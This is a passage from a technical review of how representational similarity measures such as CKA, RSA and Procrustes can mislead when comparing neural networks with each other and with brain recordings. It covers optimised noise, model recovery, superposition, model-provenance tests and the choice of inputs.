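| Mante 2013 | prefrontal cortex | 1,080 × 448 | whether colour or motion matters | 0.42 |
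| Siegel 2015 | frontal eye field | 462 × 278 | whether colour or motion matters | 0.60 |
| Hatsopoulos 2007 | motor cortex | 3,910 × 141 | direction of a reach, out of 8 | 0.04 |
| Majaj 2015 | inferior temporal cortex | 3,200 × 168 | category of an object, out of 8 | 0.05 |
| Freeman 2013 | early visual cortex | 270 × 205 | texture or noise image | 0.76 |

In the Mante and Siegel experiments, monkeys watched coloured moving dots, and a cue told them whether to report the colour or the motion.

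The researchers used linear CKA, NBS, angular versions of CKA and Procrustes, and two kinds of linear regression. One was ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and they scored it on conditions left out of the fit. The other was unregularised, and they scored it on the same data used to fit it.

The last column of the table, calculated from the dataset sizes, shows how weak the unregularised score is. With 278 random columns and 462 rows, regression can fit about 278/461 of the variance in any data, so pure noise scores about 0.60 on the Siegel recording before any optimisation.

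### What the decoders could read

On the Siegel recording, CKA and unregularised regression scores approached 1, which would suggest a near-perfect match. Yet the decoders remained much less accurate on the synthetic data than on the real neurons. Ridge regression could fail in the same way for some penalty strengths.

Cloos and colleagues also asked what counts as a good score. For each measure and recording, they found the score at which a decoder recovered 90% of the task information available in the real neurons. On the Mante recording, this threshold ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The threshold also varied between recordings. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough on the Mante recording, but a score above 0.8 was necessary on the Siegel recording.

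Some of the variation between measures is only a difference in scale. NBS and the angular Procrustes score always rank datasets in the same order, because one is a function of the other, but an angular score of 0.5 corresponds to an NBS of 0.71, and 0.8 corresponds to 0.95. Scores also vary between recordings, so no fixed cutoff, such as "above 0.8 is good", can work even for a single measure.

The decoding test has weaknesses. Cloos and colleagues fitted a separate decoder at every time step of the Siegel recording, so each had only 42 conditions to learn from. On some recordings, the synthetic data also gave better decoding than the real neurons. They suspected that optimisation had removed noise from the recording, but deleting the recording's smallest components didn't produce the same improvement, and they left the result unexplained. Decoding accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure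 of how faithful a copy is. Accuracy below the recording's is still good evidence of an unfaithful copy, because the synthetic data must then lack information that a linear decoder can read from the recording.

### Why the large components come first

The noise scored highly by matching the recording's largest principal components and little of the rest. To show this, Cloos and colleagues built a target with two components and tracked how well the optimised noise captured each. It captured the larger component first under every measure. With angular Procrustes, it captured the smaller one at moderate scores, but with CKA or linear regression, it did so only when the score was already high. The difference vanished when the two components had about equal variance.

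A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose Y reproduces the larger component exactly and contains nothing else.

| Variance of the missing component, relative to the larger one | Regression R² | Linear CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.94 |

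In the third row, an optimiser can exceed a CKA of 0.99 without fitting the second component. If that component encodes the monkey's cue, a decoder will not find the cue in the optimised noise.

The gradients of the two scores also differ. The numerator of CKA is ||X^T Y||_F², and its gradient with respect to Y is 2XX^T Y. Each step multiplies the part of Y along a given component by a factor that increases with the component's variance. These factors compound, so large components grow fastest. The numerator of NBS is the sum of the singular values of X^T Y, and its gradient is a rotated copy of X, so each step adds a little of every component in the same proportions as in X. This picture is rough because it ignores the denominators and how the researchers' optimiser, Adam, rescales each step. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that their curves reflect the optimiser as well as the measure.

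The same order appeared with the real recordings. When the researchers replaced each recording with random Gaussian numbers that had the same variance along each component, the scores at which Y captured the components hardly changed. So the order depends mostly on the variances and very little on what the neurons were doing. Anyone who knows a layer's variances can therefore estimate which components Y could be missing at a given score.

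Scale also explains why angular CKA seemed more sensitive to small components than ordinary CKA. The angular version turns a CKA of 0.99 into 0.91, which makes the gap from a perfect score of 1 easier to see, but it can't change which of two datasets scores higher.

### Which scores can occur together

A second measure might catch what the first misses, but only if one score can be high while the other is low. Cloos and colleagues tested this by optimising Y towards two target scores at once, such as a CKA of 0.9 and an angular Procrustes score of 0.3, minimising the sum of the two absolute errors. They repeated this for a grid of targets on the Siegel recording and mapped which score pairs the optimiser could reach.

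- **Angular Procrustes and CKA.** A high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but a high CKA left room for a wide range of Procrustes scores.
- **Angular Procrustes and unregularised regression.** When the Procrustes score was 0.9, regression scored above 0.9. A regression score of 0.9 implied little about Procrustes.
- **Angular Procrustes and cross-validated ridge regression.** The two could take almost any combination of values.
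- **CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances.** These were mostly independent too, whether the researchers compared the distance tables by cosine or by correlation. Centring the tables before taking the cosine made the two measures equivalent, as Williams had proved.

The pairs of scores that the optimiser reached are certainly possible, because it produced a dataset for each. The pairs it did not reach may still be possible, since an optimiser can get stuck. The implication from Procrustes to CKA also comes from one recording, and it fails in the earlier example with 10,000 equal directions.

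A high enough CKA does imply a high Procrustes score. A CKA of exactly 1 means the two Gram matrices are proportional, so the Procrustes score must also be 1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that near-perfect linear CKA likewise guarantees a correspondingly good fit after rotation and rescaling. But the CKA has to be very close to 1, since in the table above a CKA of 0.995 goes with an angular Procrustes score of 0.81.

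Harvey and colleagues explain how the gap can arise using the participation ratio of the difference between two suitably scaled Gram matrices, which measures how many directions the difference is spread over. If the difference lies along a few directions and linear readouts agree closely, the Procrustes distance must also be small. If it is spread over many directions, the readouts can agree well on average while the Procrustes distance stays large. Noise optimised for CKA can differ from its target in this second way, reproducing the large components well but making many small errors in the rest.

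### How much does a rigged match prove?

These synthetic datasets were optimised to score highly, so they show what can produce a high score, but not how often trained models get high scores in the same way. A model trained to recognise objects has no access to the monkey's neurons, and nothing in its training pushes it to match their largest components while ignoring the others. The optimised data also seem to have stopped being noise by the time they scored well, because they had captured the main structure of the recording. This makes the result less alarming. A high CKA was good evidence of agreement on the large components but poor evidence about the rest, including whatever the decoder needed.

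*Contravariance Theory* offers a more ambitious defence, arguing that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve hard enough tasks and have no redundant parts. The theory doesn't cover optimised noise, which solves no task.

Trained models do provide some evidence. Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained on the Mante and Siegel tasks with the corresponding recordings. Which networks scored as the most brain-like depended on the similarity measure, and so did whether the networks beat a baseline made by averaging the recording over all conditions. That baseline keeps each neuron's typical time course but contains no information about what the monkey saw or did, so a good model of the task should beat it.

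*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compared image models and other people's brains as predictors of a person's brain responses. It paired predictors whose accuracies were within 0.01 of each other and measured which dimensions of the target brain's responses each one recovered. Two brains recovered similar dimensions, but pairs that included a model differed more. No one had optimised these models to fool the score, yet predictors with nearly equal scores still matched the target brain in different ways.

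Researchers sometimes optimise a similarity score for legitimate reasons, but as with the optimised noise, a higher score may not mean a better match. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes models trained to represent neural data from different subjects in a similar way. The training objective included a term that rewarded similarity within each batch. Training raised CKA within the batches, but the gain didn't carry over to held-out data, where agreement measured by RSA was 0.153 without the term and 0.135 at its highest weight.

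### Does the best-fitting model turn out to be the right one?

Flexible fitting is a milder and much more common form of optimisation. Researchers often recombine each model's features linearly before comparing the model with brains or behaviour, then treat the model that predicts best as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this inference in a setting where they knew the right answer.

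They used a dataset in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. The test had four steps:

1. Fit each of twenty vision models to 4.5 million human choices, using a matrix W that remixes the features of the model's last layer. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, W has about a million adjustable numbers.
2. Adjust the randomness of each fitted model's answers to match human inconsistency. On repeated triplets, one person's choice matched the most common choice of the others 67.8% of the time.
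3. Pick one fitted model and let it generate answers to new triplets, as if it were the human participants.
4. Fit all twenty original models to these answers from scratch, and see which one best predicts answers about images left out of the fit.

If good prediction identifies the right model, the model that generated the answers should predict them best. Guessing would pick that model 5% of the time. It came first less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, less than half the time with 100,000 (a more typical size for an experiment), and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, its success rate levelled off near 70%.

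The models differed before fitting, with correlations between their tables of pairwise distances typically 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved them all towards the same human-like geometry and removed much of what distinguished them. Without fitting, a large vision transformer correctly predicted 53.7% of real human choices, and a CLIP model, trained to match images with text, predicted 47.8%. Fitting the full matrix raised these figures to 59.3% and 59.6%.

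The mistakes were also lopsided, with the same CLIP model repeatedly scoring highest on answers that other models had generated. Its geometry had changed less than most in the original fit to human choices. Models that had changed a lot were harder to recover, probably because they had to relearn a large transformation from limited and noisy answers, while a rival that started closer to human judgements needed a smaller one. Models whose fitted features had a high participation ratio were also harder to recover. The number of adjustable weights doesn't seem to explain this, since reducing each model to its own top 500 principal components, which made W the same size for all of them, didn't improve recovery.

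Restricting W made the right model easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. A researcher who picks the method with the best predictions will therefore tend to pick one that is bad at telling models apart.

CKA, which has no fitted parameters, has done better on this kind of test. In *System identification of neural systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023), the true source network got the highest CKA for every target the researchers tried. But those targets were noiseless activations from artificial networks, which make the source much easier to identify than noisy human choices do. Avitan and Golan also point out that Kornblith and colleagues didn't cross-validate the regression when they found it much worse than CKA at matching layers, so overfitting could explain part of the gap.

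Avitan and Golan simulated only behaviour, so their percentages don't carry over to brain recordings. Their candidates also always included the correct model, which made the test easier than a real experiment, where no candidate is the brain itself. When Han and colleagues left the true network out, it was hard to tell from CKA scores even whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer.

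## Do scores follow what trained networks compute?

Similarity scores only loosely follow what trained networks compute, even when nobody has optimised the scores. Networks can score as similar despite having very different abilities, or as different even though they solve the same problem perfectly. In most of these cases, the score correctly compares the networks' geometry, but people draw the wrong conclusions from it.

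### Trained, memorising and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier and those of two other networks with very different filters, one trained on random labels and one untrained. This held on average over five random seeds, whether or not the networks started from the same random weights.

Davari and colleagues tested whether the layers were also similarly useful for the task by training a linear classifier on each early layer and measuring its accuracy on test images. The accuracies differed between the networks, even though the layers had similar geometry.

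Random filters can get a high score because they preserve much of the geometry of the images. Suppose X holds the images and W holds a layer's random weights. Before any nonlinearity, the layer's Gram matrix is XWW^TX^T. With enough random filters, WW^T is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the layer's Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the images' own Gram matrix, XX^T. A trained layer that passes on the main differences between images, such as their brightness, will have a similar Gram matrix. The approximation is rough in this experiment because the first two layers had only 16 filters each, but linear CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

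An untrained network can preserve information about the task. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with binary inputs, a linear classifier applied to the layer before an untrained network's output could identify the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy.

The early-layer similarity is therefore real, but it is poor evidence that the networks learned the same things. The difference in filters is only weak evidence against CKA, since layers with different filters can have the same Gram matrix. The difference in probe accuracy is stronger evidence, but an object's class is only one of many things a linear classifier could read from a layer, and CKA averages over all of them.

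### The same scores from differently organised neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how a network distributes its computation among neurons and checked whether similarity scores changed too. They presented the paper, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML.

They trained small classifiers on MNIST digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra loss. This loss was low when neurons that preferred the same digit responded alike across images, and differently from the other neurons. It pushed the hidden layer towards separate groups of neurons, each specialized for one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

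| Property | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Attribution entropy, fully connected layer | 5.92 | 5.76 |
| Attribution overlap, fully connected layer | 0.46 | 0.41 |
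| Assortativity, second convolutional layer | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant, but all the others were. Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributes to each answer. The lower entropy and overlap indicate that the altered networks relied on sets of neurons that were more specific to each class. Higher assortativity means that neurons with the same preferred digit were more strongly connected. Individual neurons in the altered networks also responded more sharply to one digit, while those in the ordinary networks gave graded responses to several.

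The fourth row uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which treats each neuron as a point placed according to its responses and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds. Its large drop mainly confirms that the extra loss worked, because that loss was designed to cluster the neurons. The drop doesn't show that this measure is a better guide to function in general.

The usual scores hardly moved because rotating a layer's activations doesn't change them. Suppose one neuron responds only to threes and another only to sevens, so a three produces (1, 0) and a seven produces (0, 1). Rotating the layer by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both digits, but every inner product is the same, so the CKA between the two layers is exactly 1. Procrustes similarity and RSA with Euclidean distances also ignore rotations, so their agreement with CKA is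 not independent confirmation that the networks work alike.

These measures ignore rotations by design, so they can't show a researcher which neurons produce an answer. Bertram and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and say that their results limit the claims the scores can support but don't invalidate the scores.

The blur result is more troubling because it concerns the networks' outputs. But the difference is only 3.6 percentage points, and two networks that respond alike to clean digits can respond differently to blurred ones.

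Bertram and colleagues found a related problem in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. They compared small groups of neurons with the whole recorded population. With the best selection method, 5% of the neurons were enough for scores close to the maximum, and for RSA and CKA even random selection worked. Scores also changed little whether the chosen neurons covered all the response types or came from a few tight clusters. This is not very surprising, because the Gram matrix is a sum of one matrix per neuron. If many neurons carry overlapping information, a small sample gives nearly the same total after rescaling.

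The exception was a test that classified stimuli by their nearest neighbours. On one set of recordings from mouse visual cortex, its accuracy was 0.80 for widely spread neurons and 0.20 for clustered ones. Correlation-based scores had missed a loss that made the stimuli harder to tell apart.

### High CKA between models that answer differently

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. A quarter of the problems were school mathematics, and the rest covered science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question.

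| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Cases where two models gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Cases where two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

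(The "decision" is the layer at which a linear classifier first predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly.)

CKA was lower when the models gave the same answer, though it should be higher if it followed what the models compute. It was also higher on hard problems, which most models got wrong, than on easy ones. A nearest-neighbour score was likewise higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), as was CKA for the two largest models (0.901 and 0.839).

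Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a question they can't solve, which makes their activations more alike. In six models, they found a moderate correlation (magnitude 0.41 to 0.48) between attention and difficulty. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause.

The pattern clearly holds for only two of the four kinds of problem. It reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, and the gap for everyday situations was only 0.007. Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

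The comparisons also use different questions. The hard and easy groups may contain the four kinds of problem in different proportions, and the mix of inputs alone can change CKA. Models probably agree more often on easy questions, so the result for agreement may largely repeat the result for difficulty.

The claim that the models *reason* differently needs more evidence. The activations come from the end of the question, before a model has written any of its solution, and much of the reasoning in a long mathematics problem may come later. The late layers also prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so those layers could differ even in models that were about to give the same answer. The figure of 0.274 is also puzzling, because another of their analyses gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

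Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a linear classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The classifier's predictions for the second model were correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, and 5.5% in a test on more problems. They conclude that the shared information has little causal effect.

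But the classifier predicts whether an answer will be right, not what the answer is. A model could contain a rough estimate of a question's difficulty without using it to choose an answer. Removing that estimate might then change very little, even in two models that reason identically.

The experiment is still good evidence that models with high CKA don't necessarily give the same answers. The comparison with untrained models supports the same conclusion as the CIFAR-10 experiment, but more strongly. Training made the language models less alike as measured by CKA, so a CKA of 0.8 between two trained models can't be treated as learned similarity without comparing it with the score for untrained models.

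### Can CKA show that one model came from another?

Some developers have presented modified copies of open language models as their own work, which has given similarity scores a practical use as evidence of a model's origin. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed using CKA for this and compared Llama-2-7B with other models on 200 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.96 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24.

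The score also stayed high after ordinary model development. Llemma-7B still had a CKA of 0.996 with its ancestor after 700 billion tokens of further training. A version cut down to 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.94 before any retraining. Models with the same design but different training data had low scores, so a shared architecture alone did not produce high CKA.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, got much less reliable results when they ran the same kind of comparison on text from Wikipedia with more varied pairs of models. They also proposed an alternative, which finds groups of neurons that are active together in each model and checks whether the groups' activity rises and falls at the same points in a text.

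| Pair of models | Relationship | CKA | FNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | derived | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | common ancestor | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B | unrelated | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | unrelated | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | same family | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | common ancestor | 0.74 | 0.60 |
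| Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | unrelated, same design | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | derived | 0.32 | 0.57 |

No CKA cutoff correctly separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones. Solar-10.7B is an enlarged version of Mistral-7B, yet the two have a lower score than three unrelated pairs. ChatGLM2 scores higher with LLaMA3 than with its successor. However, CKA worked for models of the same design trained from scratch, one of the cases where Zhang and colleagues had found it reliable.

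The two sets of results differ even for the same models. Vicuna had a CKA of 0.9985 with Llama-2 in the earlier work but 0.74 in the later one, which used the chat version of Llama-2 and different text. Zhang and colleagues had themselves found that the gap between derived and unrelated models shrank from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 on a collection of toxic and harmless statements.

The amount of further training doesn't explain the errors either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Vicuna scored 0.74 after only 370 million tokens of further training, while Llemma scored 0.97 after almost two thousand times as many. A few massive activations could produce such erratic scores by dominating the comparison in some pairs and not in others, but this is only a guess.

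FNF separates the pairs in the table, though not by a wide margin. Among all the model pairs that Liu and colleagues tested, the lowest score between models in the same family was 0.46 and the highest between unrelated models was 0.38. Each score is also the largest of 4,096 correlations, so some will be fairly high by chance.

One problem with using CKA to detect copying is that it compares models' present geometry, which doesn't reliably show their origin. A model derived from another can change a great deal, and unrelated models can resemble each other. A high score is evidence of copying only if unrelated models rarely get one, but they did get high scores with the Wikipedia text. It would be reckless to accuse a developer of copying based only on a CKA of 0.91.

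### Correct networks that look unlike

Two networks can also get a low similarity score even though they compute the same things. This is especially likely with hard features, because they tend to take up less variance than easy ones and can often be represented in several incompatible ways.

For example, Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute XOR in at least two ways. It can check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or it can detect "only the first is on" and "only the second is on" separately. The next table shows each method as a layer of two hidden neurons, alongside a layer that copies the inputs.

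| Inputs | Method A: at least one on, not both on | Method B: only first on, only second on | Copy of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

In both methods, adding the two neurons' outputs (and subtracting 1 for method A) always gives the correct answer. But linear CKA rates the two methods as less similar to each other (0.20) than to a layer that only copies the inputs (0.63 for each), even though no weighted sum of the inputs can produce XOR.

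The score is low because the two methods discard different information while computing the same answer. Method A gives the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but separates (0, 0) from (1, 1), and method B does the reverse.

Trained networks behaved similarly in the earlier RSA comparisons, where networks trained on hard features could look less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones. In Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper, this happened even between networks trained on exactly the same tasks, and networks trained on a single hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other either. Results in the 2024 paper were much the same with cosine distances, so the choice of Euclidean distance wasn't responsible.

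In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues also tested how much of the variance gap comes from this variety of solutions. They counted the variance explained by every pattern of the inputs relevant to the hard feature, not only by the feature's final value. With this change alone, a large gap between easy and hard features remained. When the network had also learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. Together, the order of learning and the number of possible solutions therefore seem to explain most of the difference.

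Other influences have even less to do with what the network computes. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier features generally took up more variance in the last decoder layer. In small networks, combining dropout (switching off random neurons during training) with the common optimiser Adam could reverse the usual pattern, so that the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one. Two networks that had both learned every feature could therefore get different similarity scores because of a training setting.

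When neuroscientists compare models with brains, they often use the similarity between two people's brains as the upper limit on what a model could be expected to achieve, and treat the remaining differences as noise. But if two brains solve a hard problem in incompatible ways, some of those differences are part of how each brain solves it. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a model could reach the limit by matching only the easy features that everyone shares.

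They also discuss whether "bias" is the right word, since the features do differ and variance has real effects. In one of the 2024 experiments, new classifiers trained on top of a network could use either an easy or a hard feature to predict a label. When both features predicted the label equally well and very reliably, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. A score that gives more weight to the easy feature may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a later system would learn from the layer, though it is a poor guide to whether two existing networks compute the same function.

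The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Two such systems could run the same program with different keys, and their internal states would look unrelated. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learned representations tend to be simpler.

### The same features in different neurons

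A low score can also come from how a network packs its features into neurons. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using each neuron for several features. They call this superposition. It works best when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active for each input.

Suppose two layers each use two neurons to represent the same four features, f1 to f4. The features are never negative, vary independently by the same amount, and are rarely active together.

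| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | f1 − f2 | f3 − f4 |
| Layer B | f1 − f3 | f2 − f4 |

When only one feature is active, a ReLU layer that follows can recover it from either arrangement. In layer A, for example, a positive value of neuron 1 means f1 is active, and a negative value means f2 is active. Yet the linear CKA between the layers is only 0.5, and linear regression, CCA and NBS give the same score.

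If two layers each have four neurons, with one feature per neuron, and share three of their four features, their CKA is 0.75. This is higher than the CKA of the layers with identical features.

The general formula shows where this comes from. Let A and B be matrices that hold each neuron's weights on the features, with one row per neuron. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then

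CKA = ||AB^T||_F² / (||AA^T||_F × ||BB^T||_F)

The score now depends only on how each layer packs the features into neurons. If the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the two packings are random, the score averages p/m for m features in p neurons. Two layers that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons would then have a CKA of about 0.1.

Whether 0.5 is the wrong score for layers A and B depends on the kind of readout that follows them. A linear readout can't isolate f1 from f2 in layer A or from f3 in layer B, so a linear classifier can use different information from each layer. A nonlinear layer can separate the features in both. CKA is therefore a fair measure of similarity for linear readouts, but it is misleading about which features the networks have.

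Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether separating features packed into the same neurons raises similarity scores. They trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features, then compared the learned features instead of the original neurons. In small artificial models, scores typically rose for linear regression and for two measures that match individual neurons. Linear regression scores rose similarly between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains.

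The artificial models give clearer evidence because the researchers know which features the networks share. In real networks, a sparse autoencoder may miss features or produce ones the network doesn't use. It also usually produces more features than there were neurons, and the extra predictors alone could raise a regression's score.

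## How much does the choice of inputs decide the score?

The choice of inputs can move a score from one end of its range to the other without any change to the networks. A Gram matrix describes only the inputs the researcher chose, so the score depends on those inputs as well as on the two networks. This is why leaving out a tenth of the images could erase the blocks in the CKA maps of large classifiers.

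### Four dogs and four vehicles

Suppose two networks each have a layer of two neurons. In both, the first neuron separates dogs from vehicles. The second neuron sorts the dogs by size in network A and by coat length in network B.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Large long-haired dog | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Large short-haired dog | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Small long-haired dog | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
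| Small short-haired dog | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Each of four vehicles | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) |

On all eight inputs, linear CKA is 72² / (72² + 4²), or about 0.997, because the first neuron has 18 times the variance of the second. RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation gives 0.96. On the four dogs alone, the first neuron is constant, so centring removes it. CKA is then 0 and RSA is −0.5.

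Both results are correct. The networks distinguish dogs from non-dogs in similar ways but differ in which dogs they represent as alike, and the choice of inputs determines which of these facts the score reflects.

### Different features with the same geometry

The networks in the example use the same feature to separate dogs from vehicles. But Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two systems can get a high RSA score even when they use entirely different features.

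The first example used points in a plane and two measures of how alike two points are. One measure depends on the distance between the points, and the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. For clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two measures gave highly correlated tables of pairwise similarities, because points in different clusters are far apart and also lie in different directions. For clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the same two measures gave tables with a low correlation, because the clusters are far apart but lie in the same direction.

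They then repeated this with image classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on copies with a single coloured pixel whose position revealed the class. In one version, they chose the positions so that classes the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together. The rank correlation between the pixel distances and the network's distances was above 0.90. In the other versions, the pixel distances were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances or reversed them.

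| Pixel positions | Accuracy without the pixel | RSA with ordinary network, pixel present | RSA with ordinary network, pixel absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match its class distances | near chance | near the ceiling | low |
| Unrelated to them | near chance | much lower | low |
| Reverse them | near chance | lowest | low |

(The ceiling is roughly the score between two ordinary networks.)

With the pixel present, the altered networks classified perfectly. The ordinary network did not use the pixel and did equally well with or without it. So a network that relied only on one pixel could get almost as high a similarity score as a second ordinary network. Breaking the correlation, by either rearranging the pixels or removing them, lowered the score.

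These scores came from 50 test images, the five most typical of each class, so differences between classes probably had more influence than they would in a random sample.

### Could this happen with real data?

Dujmović and colleagues got a similar result with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied on a small white patch matched the RSA score of networks trained on natural images, provided that the patch positions followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings. The main comparison used only the distances between eight categories, but the effect also appeared with all 3,200 images.

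Real features may not be placed so conveniently, so for human brain data the researchers placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of the categories. They put pixels for animate things near each other, and pixels for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels again scored about as high as ordinary networks, while random positions gave significantly lower scores. The supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a p-value of 0.65 for the difference from ordinary networks, which doesn't prove the scores were equal. A network can also match an ordinary network's score without matching the brain closely.

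The hierarchy among categories makes it more plausible that systems using different features will arrange the categories similarly. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so a system that uses only texture and one that uses only shape could both place cats near dogs and far from ships.

There is less evidence that this happens in practice. Dujmović and colleagues say that their results don't show whether such confounds drive the published similarities. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, looked for a confound in the macaque data and found that a good proportion of the networks' success at predicting neural activity came from the image backgrounds, not the objects. They tested prediction rather than RSA, but their result shows that a comparison meant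 to be about object recognition can depend on something else.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how easily correlated features mislead RSA. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), RSA remained most sensitive to the feature a network had been trained to report, even when another feature was fairly strongly correlated with it. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes a simulation in which RSA soon levelled off because correlations irrelevant to the task outweighed the relevant ones. The outcome probably depends on how much variance each feature accounts for, as it does for CKA.

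### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Some of the likeness between two layers is already present in the images, since even random filters preserve much of the images' geometry. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, argue that this inflates both CKA and RSA. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained ResNet. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95. (Samples this small can also inflate CKA by chance.)

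Their correction for CKA has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the inputs themselves, K0, from the raw pixels, alongside the Gram matrices K1 and K2 of the two layers.
2. Find the multiple of K0 that best fits K1, and subtract it. The multiplier is the sum of the products of matching entries in K0 and K1, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K0. Do the same for K2.
3. The remainders may have negative eigenvalues, which no real Gram matrix has. Set these to zero.
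4. Compute CKA between the two remainders.

For RSA, they subtract the pixel distances from each layer's distances in the same way, then compute the rank correlation between the remainders, so step 3 isn't needed.

Leaving aside step 3, the corrected CKA follows from three ordinary CKA scores. If c is the score between the two layers, and a and b are their scores with the inputs, it equals

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

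This is the formula for a partial correlation. If all three scores are 0.9, the corrected score is 0.47. If c falls to 0.81 and the others stay the same, the corrected score is zero, because the inputs account for all the overlap. When layers hardly change the input geometry, the corrected score is sensitive to very small differences. For example, when both layers have a CKA of 0.99 with the inputs, lowering c from 0.990 to 0.985 halves the corrected score from 0.50 to 0.25.

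In Cui and colleagues' first example, the correction reversed which pair of networks scored as more similar. The score for the random networks dropped from 0.99 to 0.43, and the score for the original and fine-tuned networks dropped from 0.95 to 0.72. Cui and colleagues then ran several larger tests.

| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs that scored clearly above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 |
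| Share of cases where less noise in the weights gave a clearly higher score | 0.18 | 0.29 |
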